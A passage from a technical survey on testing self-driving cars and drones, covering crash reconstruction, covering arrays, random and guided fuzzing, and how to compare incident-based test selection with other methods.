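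The researchers called the road user who made the first unexpected move the initiator and the other the responder. They then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software, lining up the vehicles' paths so that a similar conflict would arise. This gave 52 simulations with Waymo as the initiator and 39 with Waymo as the responder.

The software avoided every crash when it was simulated as the initiator. It prevented 82% of crashes as the responder and made another 10% less severe. The remaining 8%, about three simulations, ended much as the original crashes had, and in all of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. According to Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), the software avoided the crash or made it less severe in all 20 simulations involving a pedestrian or cyclist.

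The perfect score as initiator is less impressive than it sounds because many fatal crashes start with a drunk, distracted or speeding driver, and software that obeys the speed limit and can't get drunk will avoid starting most of them. The responder results are more informative because the software had to react to someone else's mistake. The researchers acknowledge that neither set includes crashes that only an automated car would cause. They also ran each case with a single set of values and did not model the uncertainty in the reconstructions. A 5 mph change in the invented van's speed, for example, could turn a success into a collision.

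*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared Waymo's software with a model of a sober driver who always watches the danger. The model is a tougher comparison than the drivers who crashed, and no real person is so consistently attentive. The study again used fatal crashes in Chandler, with the software in the responder role. The software prevented 12 of the 16 conflicts, and the model driver prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model driver.

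A difference of two crashes out of 16 could easily be chance. The injury figures are somewhat stronger evidence, because the software had the lower risk in every simulated event. The later study's 75% prevention rate appears to leave out conflicts that the software avoided by driving cautiously, so it doesn't mean that the software got worse after 2021.

Fuzzing searches for crashes similar to the reported one. A tester reconstructing the van crash would choose the most likely values, perhaps a turning speed of 15 mph, and find that the automated car stops with about three metres to spare. A fuzzer would try the whole range and find that above roughly 16 mph the car can't stop before reaching the van's path. It could also change the lane, the signal or the tyre grip, or replace the van with a cyclist. *CrashAgent* (2025) describes a system that rebuilds NHTSA crashes, creates new versions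 with more vehicles, and changes one car's behaviour to produce a version without the collision.

To reconstruct a crash, the tester should vary only the details the report leaves uncertain, and state the share of plausible versions in which the system avoids the crash. When fuzzing, the tester can go beyond the report, for example to a van turning at 25 mph, as long as the result isn't presented as the original crash.

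## Combinatorial testing of settings and scenarios

Combinatorial testing is one way to sample a space that is too large to run in full. The tester chooses tests so that every small group of values appears together in at least one of them.

Suppose a tester can independently switch three variables on or off in a simulated drone flight: a geofence, breach prediction and strong wind. Testing every combination takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 flights, but four are enough to cover every pair of values for any two variables.

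| Flight | Geofence | Breach prediction | Strong wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off. If the drone fails whenever prediction is on in strong wind, flight 2 will expose the fault. If it fails only when all three are on, these flights will miss it.

### Covering arrays and their minimum size

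A set of tests has t-way coverage if every combination of values of any t variables appears in at least one test. A covering array is a compact list of tests that achieves this. CA(t, k, v) denotes an array with t-way coverage of k variables that have v values each, so the four flights form a CA(2, 3, 2). *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) uses CA(t, k, (v₁, …, vₖ)) for variables with different numbers of values.

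Each test contains only one combination of any given t variables. The tester therefore needs at least as many tests as the t variables with the most values have combinations:

number of tests ≥ product of the t largest value counts

For the three switches this gives 2 × 2 = 4, so the table above can't be any shorter. Most arrays are longer than this minimum. For pairs of on/off variables, *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact limit of C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) variables for N tests, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the half brackets mean rounding up. Six tests are enough for ten switches and nine for 50, although 50 switches have more than a quadrillion combinations.

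Adding values to each variable increases the number of tests much more than adding variables does. According to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the number of tests grows in proportion to vᵗ log k, where v is the number of values per variable, k is the number of variables, and t is the number of variables in each combination to be covered. NIST recommends keeping each variable below about ten values but sees no difficulty in having hundreds of variables.

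The same bound applies to the variables tabulated earlier for the HIFuzz geofence incident. The HIFuzz specification splits the geofence into three variables (on or off, response, and prediction), so the variables with the most values are flight mode (seven), throttle position (seven), flight state (six) and geofence response (six). The times below again assume 80 seconds per test.

| Coverage | Minimum number of tests | Time on one machine |
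|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 7 × 7 = 49 | 65 minutes |
| All triples | 7 × 7 × 6 = 294 | 6.5 hours |
| All groups of four | 7 × 7 × 6 × 6 = 1,764 | 39 hours |
| Every configuration | 160,524 | 149 days |

The figure for groups of four assumes that every flight mode can occur in every flight state, which is doubtful. Real arrays may also need two or three times the minimum. Even so, the 700 simulated tests that Chambers and colleagues ran might have been enough to cover all triples. Adding a delay variable with three bands would not change the minimums for pairs and triples, because other variables have more values.

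The minimum number of tests also depends on how the tester divides the variables. Treating the geofence as one variable with 13 settings raises the minimum to 13 × 7 = 91 for pairs and 13 × 7 × 7 = 637 for triples. The extra tests combine each complete geofence setting, including its response and prediction, with every mode and throttle position.

### Forbidding impossible combinations

Breach prediction can't work without a geofence, so flight 2 in the small example is impossible. Deleting it would also lose two valid pairs that no other flight covers: geofence off in strong wind, and prediction on in strong wind. The tester has to replace it with two flights, one for each of these pairs.

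The smallest array therefore grows from four tests to five, although the number of possible combinations falls from eight to six. A tester who lets the simulator reject impossible tests and doesn't replace them will leave gaps in the coverage.

Array generators avoid this by accepting constraints, rules such as "if prediction is on, the geofence is on". Serra and colleagues note that forbidding some pairs turns finding the smallest array from an easy problem into an NP-hard one, which no known method solves quickly for every large case. So most generators produce a valid array that may be slightly longer than necessary. A wrong constraint does more harm than a few extra tests because it removes combinations that could happen in the field.

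### How many conditions a fault needs

Covering pairs or triples makes sense only if most faults are triggered by only a few conditions. The best-known evidence is *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004), which compares several collections of faults. In recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings would have exposed 97% of the faults, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. The paper also analyses 329 error reports from a NASA system for managing scientific data, where the faults again involved few conditions.

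NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule and recommends covering groups of four to six variables when strong assurance is needed. It adds that this coverage doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

The medical figure may undercount faults that involve many conditions. Only 109 of 342 recalls contained enough information to count the conditions, and a fault with many conditions is probably harder to describe fully. Incident reports have the same weakness. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for real-time software and for software that depends on sequences of events, and drones and self-driving cars have both kinds. Speeds and distances vary continuously, so the tester has to divide them into bands and assume that one value represents each band.

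Results were worse for train control software, which resembles a flight controller more than a web browser does. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing of Industrial Embedded Software Applications* (2020) found that tests of all pairs caught 52% of the faults on average, and tests of all groups of four caught only 60%. The researchers had planted these faults, so the figures may not apply to naturally occurring ones. The researchers suggest that including timing could help.

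### Changing PX4's settings one and two at a time

Purandare and Cohen studied 50 parameters in the drone software PX4. They first changed one parameter at a time, which took 50 × 4 = 200 tests because each had four alternatives to its default. They then tested every possible pair of changes, which took (50 × 49 ÷ 2) × 4 × 4 = 19,600 tests. Finally, they chose eight parameters that affect pitch and roll, gave each three values and ran all 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations.

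| What changed | Tests | Failed | Failed during takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter | 200 | 30 (15.0%) | 12 (6%) |
| Two parameters | 19,600 | 7,814 (39.9%) | 2,576 (13.1%) |
| Eight parameters, every combination | 6,561 | 3,194 (48.7%) | 2,448 (37.3%) |

The 30 values that caused failures on their own belonged to 24 parameters and tended to lie at the ends of the permitted ranges. Some of these failures are unsurprising, since a drone with its maximum thrust set to zero can't take off. But the overall gains for pitch rate and roll rate, which scale how strongly the drone corrects its rotation, failed at both their lowest and highest values and worked in between. A tester who assumed that a setting gets steadily safer in one direction could miss one of those limits.

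Much of the increase from 15% to almost 40% is simple arithmetic, because each bad value appears in many pairs. The counts that Purandare and Cohen published make it possible to separate this effect from real interactions:

| Values in the pair | Tests | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one fails alone | 5,452 | 5,284 (97%) |
| Both are safe alone | 14,148 | 2,530 (18%) |

The 18% figure is more useful for someone tuning a drone, because it means that two new settings that each tested safe alone still carry a substantial risk when used together. Conversely, 168 flights succeeded with a value that had failed alone, because the second change prevented the failure.

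For the eight-parameter tests, the researchers left out every value that had failed alone, so all 3,194 failures came from combinations. But they included values close to the failing ones and chose parameters that users had often complained about, so the 48.7% doesn't describe PX4 settings in general. In one example, three individually safe values together made the drone crash soon after takeoff, and two further changes prevented the crash.

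| Parameter | Default | Flight that crashed | Flight that landed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch-rate correction | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Roll-rate correction | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Roll-angle correction | 6.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Overall pitch-rate gain | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Maximum pitch rate | 220 | 220 | 110 |

The rescued drone strayed from its path but completed the mission. PX4 uses the pitch-rate correction and the overall gain together, and their product was 0.03 in the crash and 0.09 in the rescued flight. The second product is close to 0.08, a pitch-rate correction that was safe with the default gain, and this probably explains part of the rescue. PX4's documentation mentions the link between these two parameters but not one among the three that caused the crash.

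The effect of a higher gain depends on the pitch-rate correction. When the correction was 0.03, 1% of flights succeeded with the two lower gains and 56% with the highest. With larger corrections, the highest gain reduced the success rate from 77% to 49%. Separate limits for each parameter can't account for this dependence. *RouthSearch* (2025) presents a method for finding a joint valid range for three related control parameters. The method helped to find three bugs in PX4 and ArduPilot.

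Purandare and Cohen used one simulator, one model of quadcopter and one mission with eight waypoints. A heavier drone or a harder mission could easily have different safe combinations.

### When one failure masks another

A test with two changes leaves 48 of the 50 parameters at their defaults, so the tester knows where to look if it fails. A covering array sets all 50 parameters in each test, and with five values each, about 40 will typically differ from the default. Each test covers 1,225 pairs, so covering every pair of values takes at least 25 tests, compared with 19,600 when each test changes only two parameters.

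For these parameters, though, the array would be almost useless. Of the 24 parameters with values that failed alone, 19 had one bad value out of five, four had two, and one had three. If a test chose all its values at random, the chance of avoiding every bad value would be:

0.8¹⁹ × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 0.0007

That is about one test in 1,300. Nearly every test in a small array would contain a bad value and probably fail because of it, so the tester would learn little about the other combinations. An earlier study that Purandare also worked on tried pairwise arrays on PX4, and most of the configurations failed. Purandare and Cohen think they probably failed because they were far from the defaults.

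One failure can disrupt a run so that it never properly tests the other combinations in it, which researchers call masking. If the drone flips over on takeoff, for example, the flight does not test its landing speed, though the array nominally still has full coverage. *Feedback driven adaptive combinatorial testing* describes a way to recover the lost combinations. After each round, the program looks for signs of masking, estimates which values caused it and generates a new array in which the masked combinations can run.

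Removing the 30 bad values first would not be enough here, because 18% of the pairs of safe values also failed and each test in an array would contain hundreds of pairs. Making a few changes at a time from a working configuration is a better way to tune such parameters. Covering arrays are better suited to modes, pilot actions and weather, where most combinations work. At SaFUZZ's failure rate of about 0.7%, an array of 100 tests would produce fewer than one failure on average, so masking would be rare.

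### Covering driving scenarios

Tuncali and colleagues applied a covering array to a simulated street with parked cars and a pedestrian who steps out between them. Their 16 variables, which included the cars' colours and models, the pedestrian's clothes and walking speed, and fog, had about 31 billion combinations. An array of 47 tests covered all 2,562 pairs of values, a task that requires at least 25 tests. Colour mattered because the simulated car relied on a camera. In one test, the car's perception software failed to detect a white vehicle ahead, but the car swerved in time. The researchers then kept the colours and models from that test, varied the positions and walking speed, and found a version that ended in a rear-end collision.

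*ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) tests a complete driving system on a larger scale. The tool won first place among more than 110 teams in a competition for testing autonomous vehicles. It starts with abstract scenarios, which name a category for each condition but no exact values. In a simplified example, the weather is sunny, rainy or cloudy, the road is straight or has a T-junction, and the car goes straight, turns left or makes a U-turn. Pairing categories from different conditions gives 9 + 6 + 6 = 21 pairs. A constraint rules out a left turn on a straight road, leaving 20.

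ComOpT adds one scenario at a time, picking the one that covers the most new pairs. If the first scenario is a sunny day with the car going straight on a straight road, the next might be a U-turn at a T-junction in the rain, which covers three new pairs. A tester who runs out of time therefore still has a varied set of scenarios.

To make a concrete test, the program searches the simulator's map for a suitable place. For a T-junction, it looks for three roads meeting at angles of roughly 180, 90 and 90 degrees. It then places the car and other road users and draws values from set ranges, such as 30% to 100% cloud cover for "cloudy". Li and colleagues generated 15 abstract scenarios for all-pairs coverage, made three concrete tests from each, and ran them on version 6 of Apollo. When a test went smoothly, the program added another vehicle and adjusted that vehicle's starting position so that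 it would reach a point on Apollo's path just before Apollo did.

| Tests | Number | With any problem | With a collision or near-collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the abstract scenarios | 45 | 39 (87%) | 5 (11%) |
| With an added vehicle | 273 | 243 (89%) | 130 (48%) |

The high overall rates include harsh braking and other discomfort. Among the more serious faults, Apollo failed to keep a safe distance, ran red lights when it had room to stop, and failed to make simple right turns because it didn't change lanes first. Finding these ordinary driving errors by covering the categories took little effort, but most of the dangerous events came from the added vehicles. Some of those conflicts may have been difficult for any driver to avoid, since the program was designed to cause a collision. Like the SoVAR tests, these tests skipped perception by giving Apollo the true positions of other objects.

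More recent work uses combinations at particular stages of testing. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) discusses using them to cover road layouts, because randomly chosen routes are unlikely to include enough roundabouts. In *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025), a covering method first selects ranges of values, random sampling then picks exact values within them, and clustering reduces the results to a few representative dangerous scenarios.

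*WM-Cov* (2026) uses coverage to score a set of simulated drives. It sorts each drive by its operating conditions, the interaction between road users, the level of risk, the car's behaviour, the type of failure and whether the drive is valid as a test. The score combines coverage of single categories with coverage of selected pairs:

score = α × single-category coverage + (1 − α) × pair coverage

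The tester chooses α, a weight between 0 and 1. Coverage in a covering array depends only on the inputs, but this score also depends on what happened in the simulation. A hundred different inputs that all lead to the same uneventful drive would score poorly. But the score also rises when the test set includes more types of failure, so a low score could mean either that the tests are weak or that the car has few faults to find.

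### Order, timing and missing variables

A covering array guarantees that if particular values of t or fewer listed variables always cause a failure, at least one test will include those values together. That test will reveal the fault if it runs properly, nothing masks the failure and the oracle detects it. The guarantee doesn't cover values between the chosen ones, such as a throttle position halfway between neutral and "just above neutral".

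An array also doesn't cover the order of events unless the tester makes order a variable. Moving the throttle before switching to Stabilized mode can produce a different flight from moving it afterward, even though both flights contain the same pair of actions. Exact timing is even harder to cover, because a tester who adds ranges of delays to an array would still have to repeat each test with different delays to catch an intermittent fault like the one in the SaFUZZ takeoff tests.

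The most serious gap in combinatorial testing is that it misses conditions nobody listed. Li and colleagues argue that replaying and varying known crashes can't show that a set of tests is diverse or complete. That is a fair criticism of relying on incidents alone, but ComOpT's own completeness covers only the categories its users supply. A list without work zones, however many combinations it covered, would have missed all four collisions in Parashar and Fan's first 20 tests. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier researchers who found no systematic way to decide which coverage is meaningful when choosing driving parameters by combinatorial testing. Incident reports can help by suggesting variables and values that a tester would not have thought of.

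An array built from an incident may not include the incident itself. The 2023 geofence flight involved Stabilized mode, a flying drone, a throttle just above neutral, wind and no geofence response. These five values form ten pairs, and a pairwise array could spread those pairs over ten different flights without combining all five values in any of them. The tester should therefore add the recorded incident as a separate test, and a few versions that change one or two of its values.

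## Random testing, guided search and how they compare with incident-based selection

A tester can also draw every value at random, with no covering array and no incident report. This takes little preparation, and the chance of finding a failure is easy to calculate. If a share p of all possible tests would fail and the tester draws n of them independently, then:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

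At SaFUZZ's failure rate of about 0.7%, 100 random runs would have about a 50% chance of including at least one failure, and 427 runs would have a 95% chance. A tester can estimate the number of runs needed for a 95% chance by dividing 3 by the failure rate.

The formula also gives the chance that random tests include a particular combination of the HIFuzz geofence variables, such as the triple of Stabilized mode, flying, and throttle just above neutral. The times assume 80 seconds per test.

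| Combination | Share of tests | Chance of appearing in 700 runs | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given triple of values | 1 in 294 | 91% | 880 (20 hours) |
| A given group of four values | 1 in 1,764 | 33% | 5,280 (5 days) |

These figures describe a hypothetical campaign, because Chambers and colleagues don't claim that their 700 simulated tests were a uniform random sample. On average, 700 uniform random tests would miss about 27 of the 294 combinations of mode, state and throttle, whereas a covering array could include them all in far fewer tests.

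The array's advantage almost disappears if a fault is intermittent. Suppose a triple causes a failure only one time in ten. Repeating a 294-test array until it reaches 700 runs would give about a 22% chance of seeing the failure, and 700 random runs would give 21%, so the tester needs more runs with either method.

Random testing is also informative when nothing fails. If 700 uniformly random runs all passed, the tester could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.43% of the tests in that space would fail. This bound doesn't measure the risk of a real flight, because real flights don't use every combination equally often.

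Random tests are less likely to hit narrow ranges of values. *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) describes a fault in Autoware that made a turning car hit a stationary obstacle. In the paper's tests, the obstacle had to be between 14.6 and 15.26 metres from the car's starting point. If a tester placed it at random along a 50-metre stretch, about one run in 76 would put it in that range, and the tester would need 226 runs for a 95% chance of doing so at least once. At the paper's average of 150 seconds per run, testing for this one fault would take more than nine hours.

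### Guided search

Guided search uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. The program runs some tests, scores how close each came to failing, makes small changes to those that came closest and runs the new versions. An obstacle just outside the dangerous range of positions might leave the car very little clearance, so the program would try placing it nearby.

Kim and colleagues built a fuzzer called DriveFuzz that works this way. Its 40 seeds came from the CARLA simulator's maps, not from crashes. Each was a start and a destination in sunny weather with no other traffic. DriveFuzz adds a vehicle, a pedestrian or a slippery puddle and runs several variations. It records a failure if the car collides, breaks a traffic rule or stands still for 60 seconds without a good reason. If no variation fails, DriveFuzz keeps the one with the worst driving and adds something else to it. The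 score is:

score = −(A + B + T + O + U + c ÷ d)

A, B and T count the moments of hard acceleration, hard braking and hard turning. O counts the moments when the car turned more sharply than it steered, and U counts those when it turned less sharply. The distance d is the closest the car came to another road user, and c is a weight the tester chooses. The lowest score is the most promising.

The value of c can change which run the search continues from. Suppose one run has three moments of hard braking and a closest distance of 5 metres, while another has smooth driving and a closest distance of 1 metre. With c = 1, the scores are −3.2 and −1, so the search continues from the first run. With c = 10, they are −5 and −10, so it continues from the second.

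In about a week, DriveFuzz found 34 bugs, 33 of them new. Eighteen were in Autoware, 13 in a simpler driving program supplied with CARLA, and three in CARLA itself. To test whether the score helped, Kim and colleagues ran DriveFuzz on Autoware three times with the score and three times without it, for six hours each time, from the same seed. It found an average of 19 failures with the score and 10 without. This is much better evidence that the score helps find more failures than that it helps find more bugs, because the 19 failures came from only three bugs.

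DriveFuzz also limits the speed of other vehicles, for example to 20 mph, to avoid crashes that the car under test couldn't prevent. Like SoVAR's speed rule, this limit excludes the speeding SUV from Scottsdale. The search can also get stuck in a local optimum, where it keeps refining one kind of near miss and never reaches a different failure. DriveFuzz reduces this risk by moving to a new seed after a set number of unsuccessful rounds.

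Some failures are hard to score usefully. In the drone geofence incident, the tester could score each flight by its maximum height or its distance beyond the fence. But the software either follows a pilot's mode request during takeoff or ignores it, so a search has no near misses to improve on. Varying the delay systematically would probably work better.

### Better starting points for the search

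*Dance of the ADS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents ScenarioFuzz, a "historically-informed" fuzzer that draws on earlier test runs, not accidents. It builds its seeds by extracting junctions, traffic lights and possible paths from a map. It then makes 100 variations of a seed, uses a neural network trained on previous results to predict which will fail, and runs only the three most promising in the simulator.

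ScenarioFuzz exposed 58 bugs in six driving systems. The researchers also compared it on all six with DriveFuzz and with a version of DriveFuzz that used ScenarioFuzz's seeds. They ran five trials per system and published the averages. The totals below are the sums of those averages across the six systems.

| Tool | Runs | Runs with an error | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveFuzz | 389 | 199 | 51% |
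| DriveFuzz with ScenarioFuzz's seeds | 998 | 314 | 31% |
| ScenarioFuzz | 993 | 410 | 41% |

DriveFuzz had the highest failure rate but found the fewest errors. Its runs took longer because its routes could cross much of a city, whereas the map-based seeds kept each run within a small area. Changing only the seeds uncovered an average of 63% more errors per system, and the full ScenarioFuzz method uncovered 103% more. The choice of seeds clearly matters, although these seeds were not based on incidents.

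On a straight road, ScenarioFuzz found fewer errors than an older fuzzer, AV-Fuzzer, which changes the speeds and lanes of two nearby vehicles and favours runs in which they come close to the test car. In six hours, AV-Fuzzer found 60 errors and ScenarioFuzz 33. AV-Fuzzer's crashes were mostly repeated cases of other cars cutting in, while ScenarioFuzz's were more varied. At a crossroads, ScenarioFuzz found 25 errors and AV-Fuzzer none, because the vehicles in AV-Fuzzer's scenario never crossed the test car's path.

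### Fuzzing a drone's configuration

Fuzzers for drone settings need a quick way of choosing which values to test in a simulated flight. RVFuzzer, an early example, uses binary search, which repeatedly halves a range to find where safe values end. PGFuzz takes safety rules from the documentation and looks for inputs that break them.

LGDFuzzer, the tool in *Control Parameters Considered Harmful*, learns from flight logs to predict the drone's next position and movement. It combines and changes promising sets of control parameter values, then tests the suspicious ones in a simulator. Simulation confirmed 2,036 of the 2,319 configurations it flagged, or 88%. The training logs all came from one mission, so the predictions may be less reliable for other flights.

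*UAVConfigFuzzer* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) needs no training logs because it reuses the part of PX4 that calculates where the drone should go next. The calculation takes 27 milliseconds, compared with about 28 seconds for a simulated flight. The fuzzer looks for settings that produce target paths that stop, stray from the mission or climb and descend too abruptly, then checks those settings in a simulator. It found that an overall horizontal speed setting of exactly zero left the drone stuck, although nearby values on both sides worked. Binary search can easily miss such an isolated bad value. The quick calculation assumes still air and a drone that follows its targets perfectly, so it would probably miss the rotation settings that made Purandare and Cohen's simulated drones crash.

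Wang and colleagues studied ten years of ArduPilot issue reports and found that 58 of 207 logic bugs (28%) involved assignment statements, the lines that calculate a value and store it. Their fuzzer, ADGFUZZ, traces which variables in the code feed into each assignment, uses the variables' names to find related settings and commands, and varies those inputs together. It found one bug in which two individually harmless settings, one for maximum battery voltage and one for minimum motor output, could together shut down a motor and crash the drone. Past reports can therefore guide a fuzzer toward a type of fault even if none of them is used as a seed.

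### Direct comparisons on drones

Wang and colleagues also ran a version of ADGFUZZ that chose inputs at random. Each version had 24 hours per vehicle.

| ArduPilot vehicle | Bugs found by ADGFUZZ | Bugs found with random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-rotor drone | 60 | 34 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 54 | 31 |
| Ground vehicle | 42 | 25 |

The random version mainly found software crashes, many of them triggered by a single bad value. ADGFUZZ found about 70% to 75% more bugs, including more that depended on how several variables interacted. Among the drone comparisons, this comes closest to testing incident-based selection, because ADGFUZZ used issue reports to help decide where to look. But it doesn't separate the effect of those reports from the effects of the code analysis and the order in which ADGFUZZ tried its inputs.

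Proma (2026), in *Targeting the Right Situations*, simulated a drone in an underground mine and compared testing it in random conditions with testing it in dangerous ones. Proma planted five faults, such as a reversed condition in the code or a wrong arithmetic operator, each in a separate copy of PX4. One set of tests drew conditions uniformly at random. The other used only conditions with a risk score above 0.7, such as narrow, dark tunnels. The score came from fuzzy logic, which is unrelated to fuzzing and lets a statement be partly true, so a tunnel can count as somewhat narrow.

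| Planted fault | Detected in 10 random runs | Detected in 10 high-risk runs |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4 | 10 |
| Boundary value | 2 | 9 |
| Stored value | 1 | 10 |
| Condition | 5 | 9 |
| Arithmetic and stored value together | 0 | 10 |
| All five | 12 of 50 (24%) | 48 of 50 (96%) |

The difference is too large to be due to chance, but random testing would do better with more runs. A fault that it detects one time in ten would have a 95% chance of showing up within 29 runs. More seriously, Proma doesn't report how often the unmodified software failed in the high-risk tunnels. If it failed often, some of the detections may have had little to do with the planted faults. The five faults, which the researcher chose, may also differ from the mistakes developers make. Still, the study supports the idea of concentrating tests where danger seems likely, which is also why testers use incident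 reports.

*Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (Shrinah, Bennett and Eder, 2026) used a small neural network as a surrogate, or fast approximate model, to choose tests of PX4's obstacle avoidance. Each test placed two boxes near the route. The network predicted how close the drone would come to them, and the program simulated only a varied selection of the layouts that looked dangerous. A test counted as critical if the drone came within 1.5 metres of a box. Of 900 simulated layouts, 375 (42%) were critical, compared with 265 of the 2,716 random layouts (10%) that the researchers used to develop the network.

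The fourfold advantage does not count those 2,716 runs. If a new user had to make them first, the total would be 3,616 runs and 640 critical tests, or 18%. The same number of runs at the random rate would give about 353, so the surrogate would find less than twice as many at first, although its advantage would grow with each reuse. This comparison is rough because the random layouts used a single straight flight, while the other tests used three more complex missions. On those missions, the surrogate's typical error was between 0.7 and 1.5 metres, which is large compared with a 1.5-metre threshold.

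Drone-testing competitions allow fairer comparisons because every tool tests the same software on the same missions with a fixed number of simulations (100 per mission in 2025). Shrinah and colleagues recalculated the published results and added their own tool, which came first under the 2024 and 2025 rules and second under the 2026 rules. But they developed it after seeing the missions and most of the rules, an advantage the original entrants lacked.

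Pseudo-Random had the best overall rank among the original 2025 entrants. It was probably a tool that two of the same researchers had published that year, which used a simplified flight model to help choose random obstacle layouts. Another entrant, PALM, ranked much lower despite having 40 confirmed critical tests to Pseudo-Random's 24. The scoring rules gave more points when the drone passed closer to an obstacle, then divided those points by the flight time and by the square of the number of obstacles. A test with three obstacles therefore earned less than half as much as an otherwise equal test with two. The rules also rewarded variety, so ranking entrants only by their number of dangerous flights would have produced a different winner.

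### The untested advantage of incident seeds

No published study compares HIFuzz or SaFUZZ with random or combinatorial testing. Chambers and colleagues show that both tools find real problems, but they don't show that the same number of random runs would have found fewer. The SaFUZZ team compared the tool's findings with what its developers discovered, but not with the results of random runs.

The nearest published comparison for cars is in *LeGEND*, which starts from accident reports. LeGEND found more critical scenarios, and more types of them, than a random baseline. AV-Fuzzer produced 297 critical scenarios in 12 hours, but they belonged to only four types, all of which LeGEND also found. This suggests accident reports can add variety. However, LeGEND and AV-Fuzzer also search in different ways and can create different scenes, so the accident reports may not explain the whole difference.

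*From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) makes a similar comparison on Apollo between LeGEND, which starts from accident reports, and a new method that starts from random scenarios. The methods again differ in both starting point and search, so neither result could show how much the reports help.

A better design would change only the seeds. Tu, Niu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Multi-modal Traffic Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing*, replacing the original seeds of two existing fuzzers with the same number of scenes built from written descriptions and pictures. The fuzzers then found 33% to 124% more failures. Nobody appears to have published the same kind of experiment comparing seeds from incident reports with equally detailed ordinary scenes.

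### Failure rates from different test spaces

Suppose a drone fails in half of all tests that combine strong wind with a low throttle, and never fails otherwise. If that combination makes up 1% of one tester's test space and 20% of another's, the testers will report failure rates of 0.5% and 10% for the same drone.

The same fuzzer can produce very different failure rates in different studies. DriveFuzz triggered a failure in 169 of 1,000 runs (17%) in *Bug2Scenario* (2026), compared with 51% in the ScenarioFuzz study. Those 169 failures carried 150 labels for running a red light and 23 for collisions. A manual check found the wrong combination of labels in 13 cases and was inconclusive in another 19. One fault can cause many red-light failures. In the ScenarioFuzz tests, for example, Autoware could not recognise any of CARLA's traffic lights, so it could fail at one junction after another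 without revealing anything new.

Studies also define failure differently. DriveFuzz counts a car as stuck after 60 seconds, while ScenarioFuzz typically waits more than five minutes. Shrinah and colleagues count a drone's close pass as critical even without a collision.

Studies also define "random" differently, so a tool that beats one random baseline wouldn't necessarily beat the others. Proma drew conditions evenly from the whole space. Shrinah and colleagues drew evenly from categories that they had designed to give varied layouts. They expected this to find far more critical tests than purely random placement. In *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), random testing means changing existing seeds without feedback.

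### A fair experiment

To measure what incident reports add, a drone team could take an old version of its software and collect the incidents reported up to that date. It would then compare five ways of choosing tests:

- random variations of incident seeds
- random variations of ordinary missions
- guided search from incident seeds
- guided search from ordinary missions
- a covering array

All five should use the same variables, ranges, simulator and oracle. Comparing the first four separates the effect of the seeds from the effect of the search. If incident seeds help only when the search is random, for instance, a team that already has a good guided fuzzer may gain little from reading incident reports.

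The main result should be the number of distinct faults, not the number of failed runs. The team should leave out faults that the chosen incidents had already revealed, or the incident seeds would be credited with finding what the reporters had already found. It could also count how many of the bugs fixed in later versions each method exposed, and add planted faults to see which ones all five methods missed. The people who judge the failures shouldn't know which method produced them.

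Each method needs repeated trials because one lucky trial could otherwise decide the result. With 700 tests per trial and 20 trials per method, the experiment would take 70,000 runs. At 80 seconds each, that is 65 days on one machine or about a week on ten. The team should also count the hours spent reading reports, listing variables and training any surrogate. If converting incidents takes two weeks, random testing could complete about 15,000 more runs on one machine in that time.

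### Choosing and combining the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | What it finds well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident-based | A detailed report and a simulator that can reproduce the event | Nothing beyond the tests it runs | Failures similar to one that has happened, including unexpected conditions | Hazards that nobody has met or reported |
| Combinatorial | A list of variables and values, with correct constraints | Every allowed combination of t listed values appears in a test | Repeatable faults that need few conditions | Unlisted conditions, values between those chosen, timing |
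| Random | Ranges and a way to draw from them evenly | A known chance of hitting any failure that fills a given share of the space | Common failures, and an estimate of how common they are | Rare combinations and narrow ranges |
| Guided | A score that changes as a test gets closer to failure | Usually nothing | Narrow dangerous ranges, and many failures per hour | Failures without near misses, and other types while it refines one |

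A team with one machine and one week could use all four. At 80 seconds per test, it would have time for 7,560 runs, which it might divide as follows for the geofence incident.

| Stage | Tests |
|---|---|
| The recorded incident and 19 close variations, 20 times each | 400 |
| A covering array for all triples, allowing three times the minimum length | About 900 |
| Uniform random tests | 2,000 |
| Guided search from the closest calls so far | About 4,260 |

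The tester starts by trying to reproduce the incident because, if that fails, something may be wrong with the simulation. The array then checks the listed conditions more widely. If all 2,000 random tests pass, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.15% of the tests in the space would fail. That estimate should exclude results from the other three stages because those tests weren't chosen at random.

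The random stage is also a baseline for the guided search. If guided search finds no more distinct faults per thousand runs than random testing, the team should change the score or stop using it. When an incident provides no useful score, as with the ignored mode request, it is better to use the last 4,260 runs to repeat suspicious combinations with different delays.

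## Deciding whether a test failed and why

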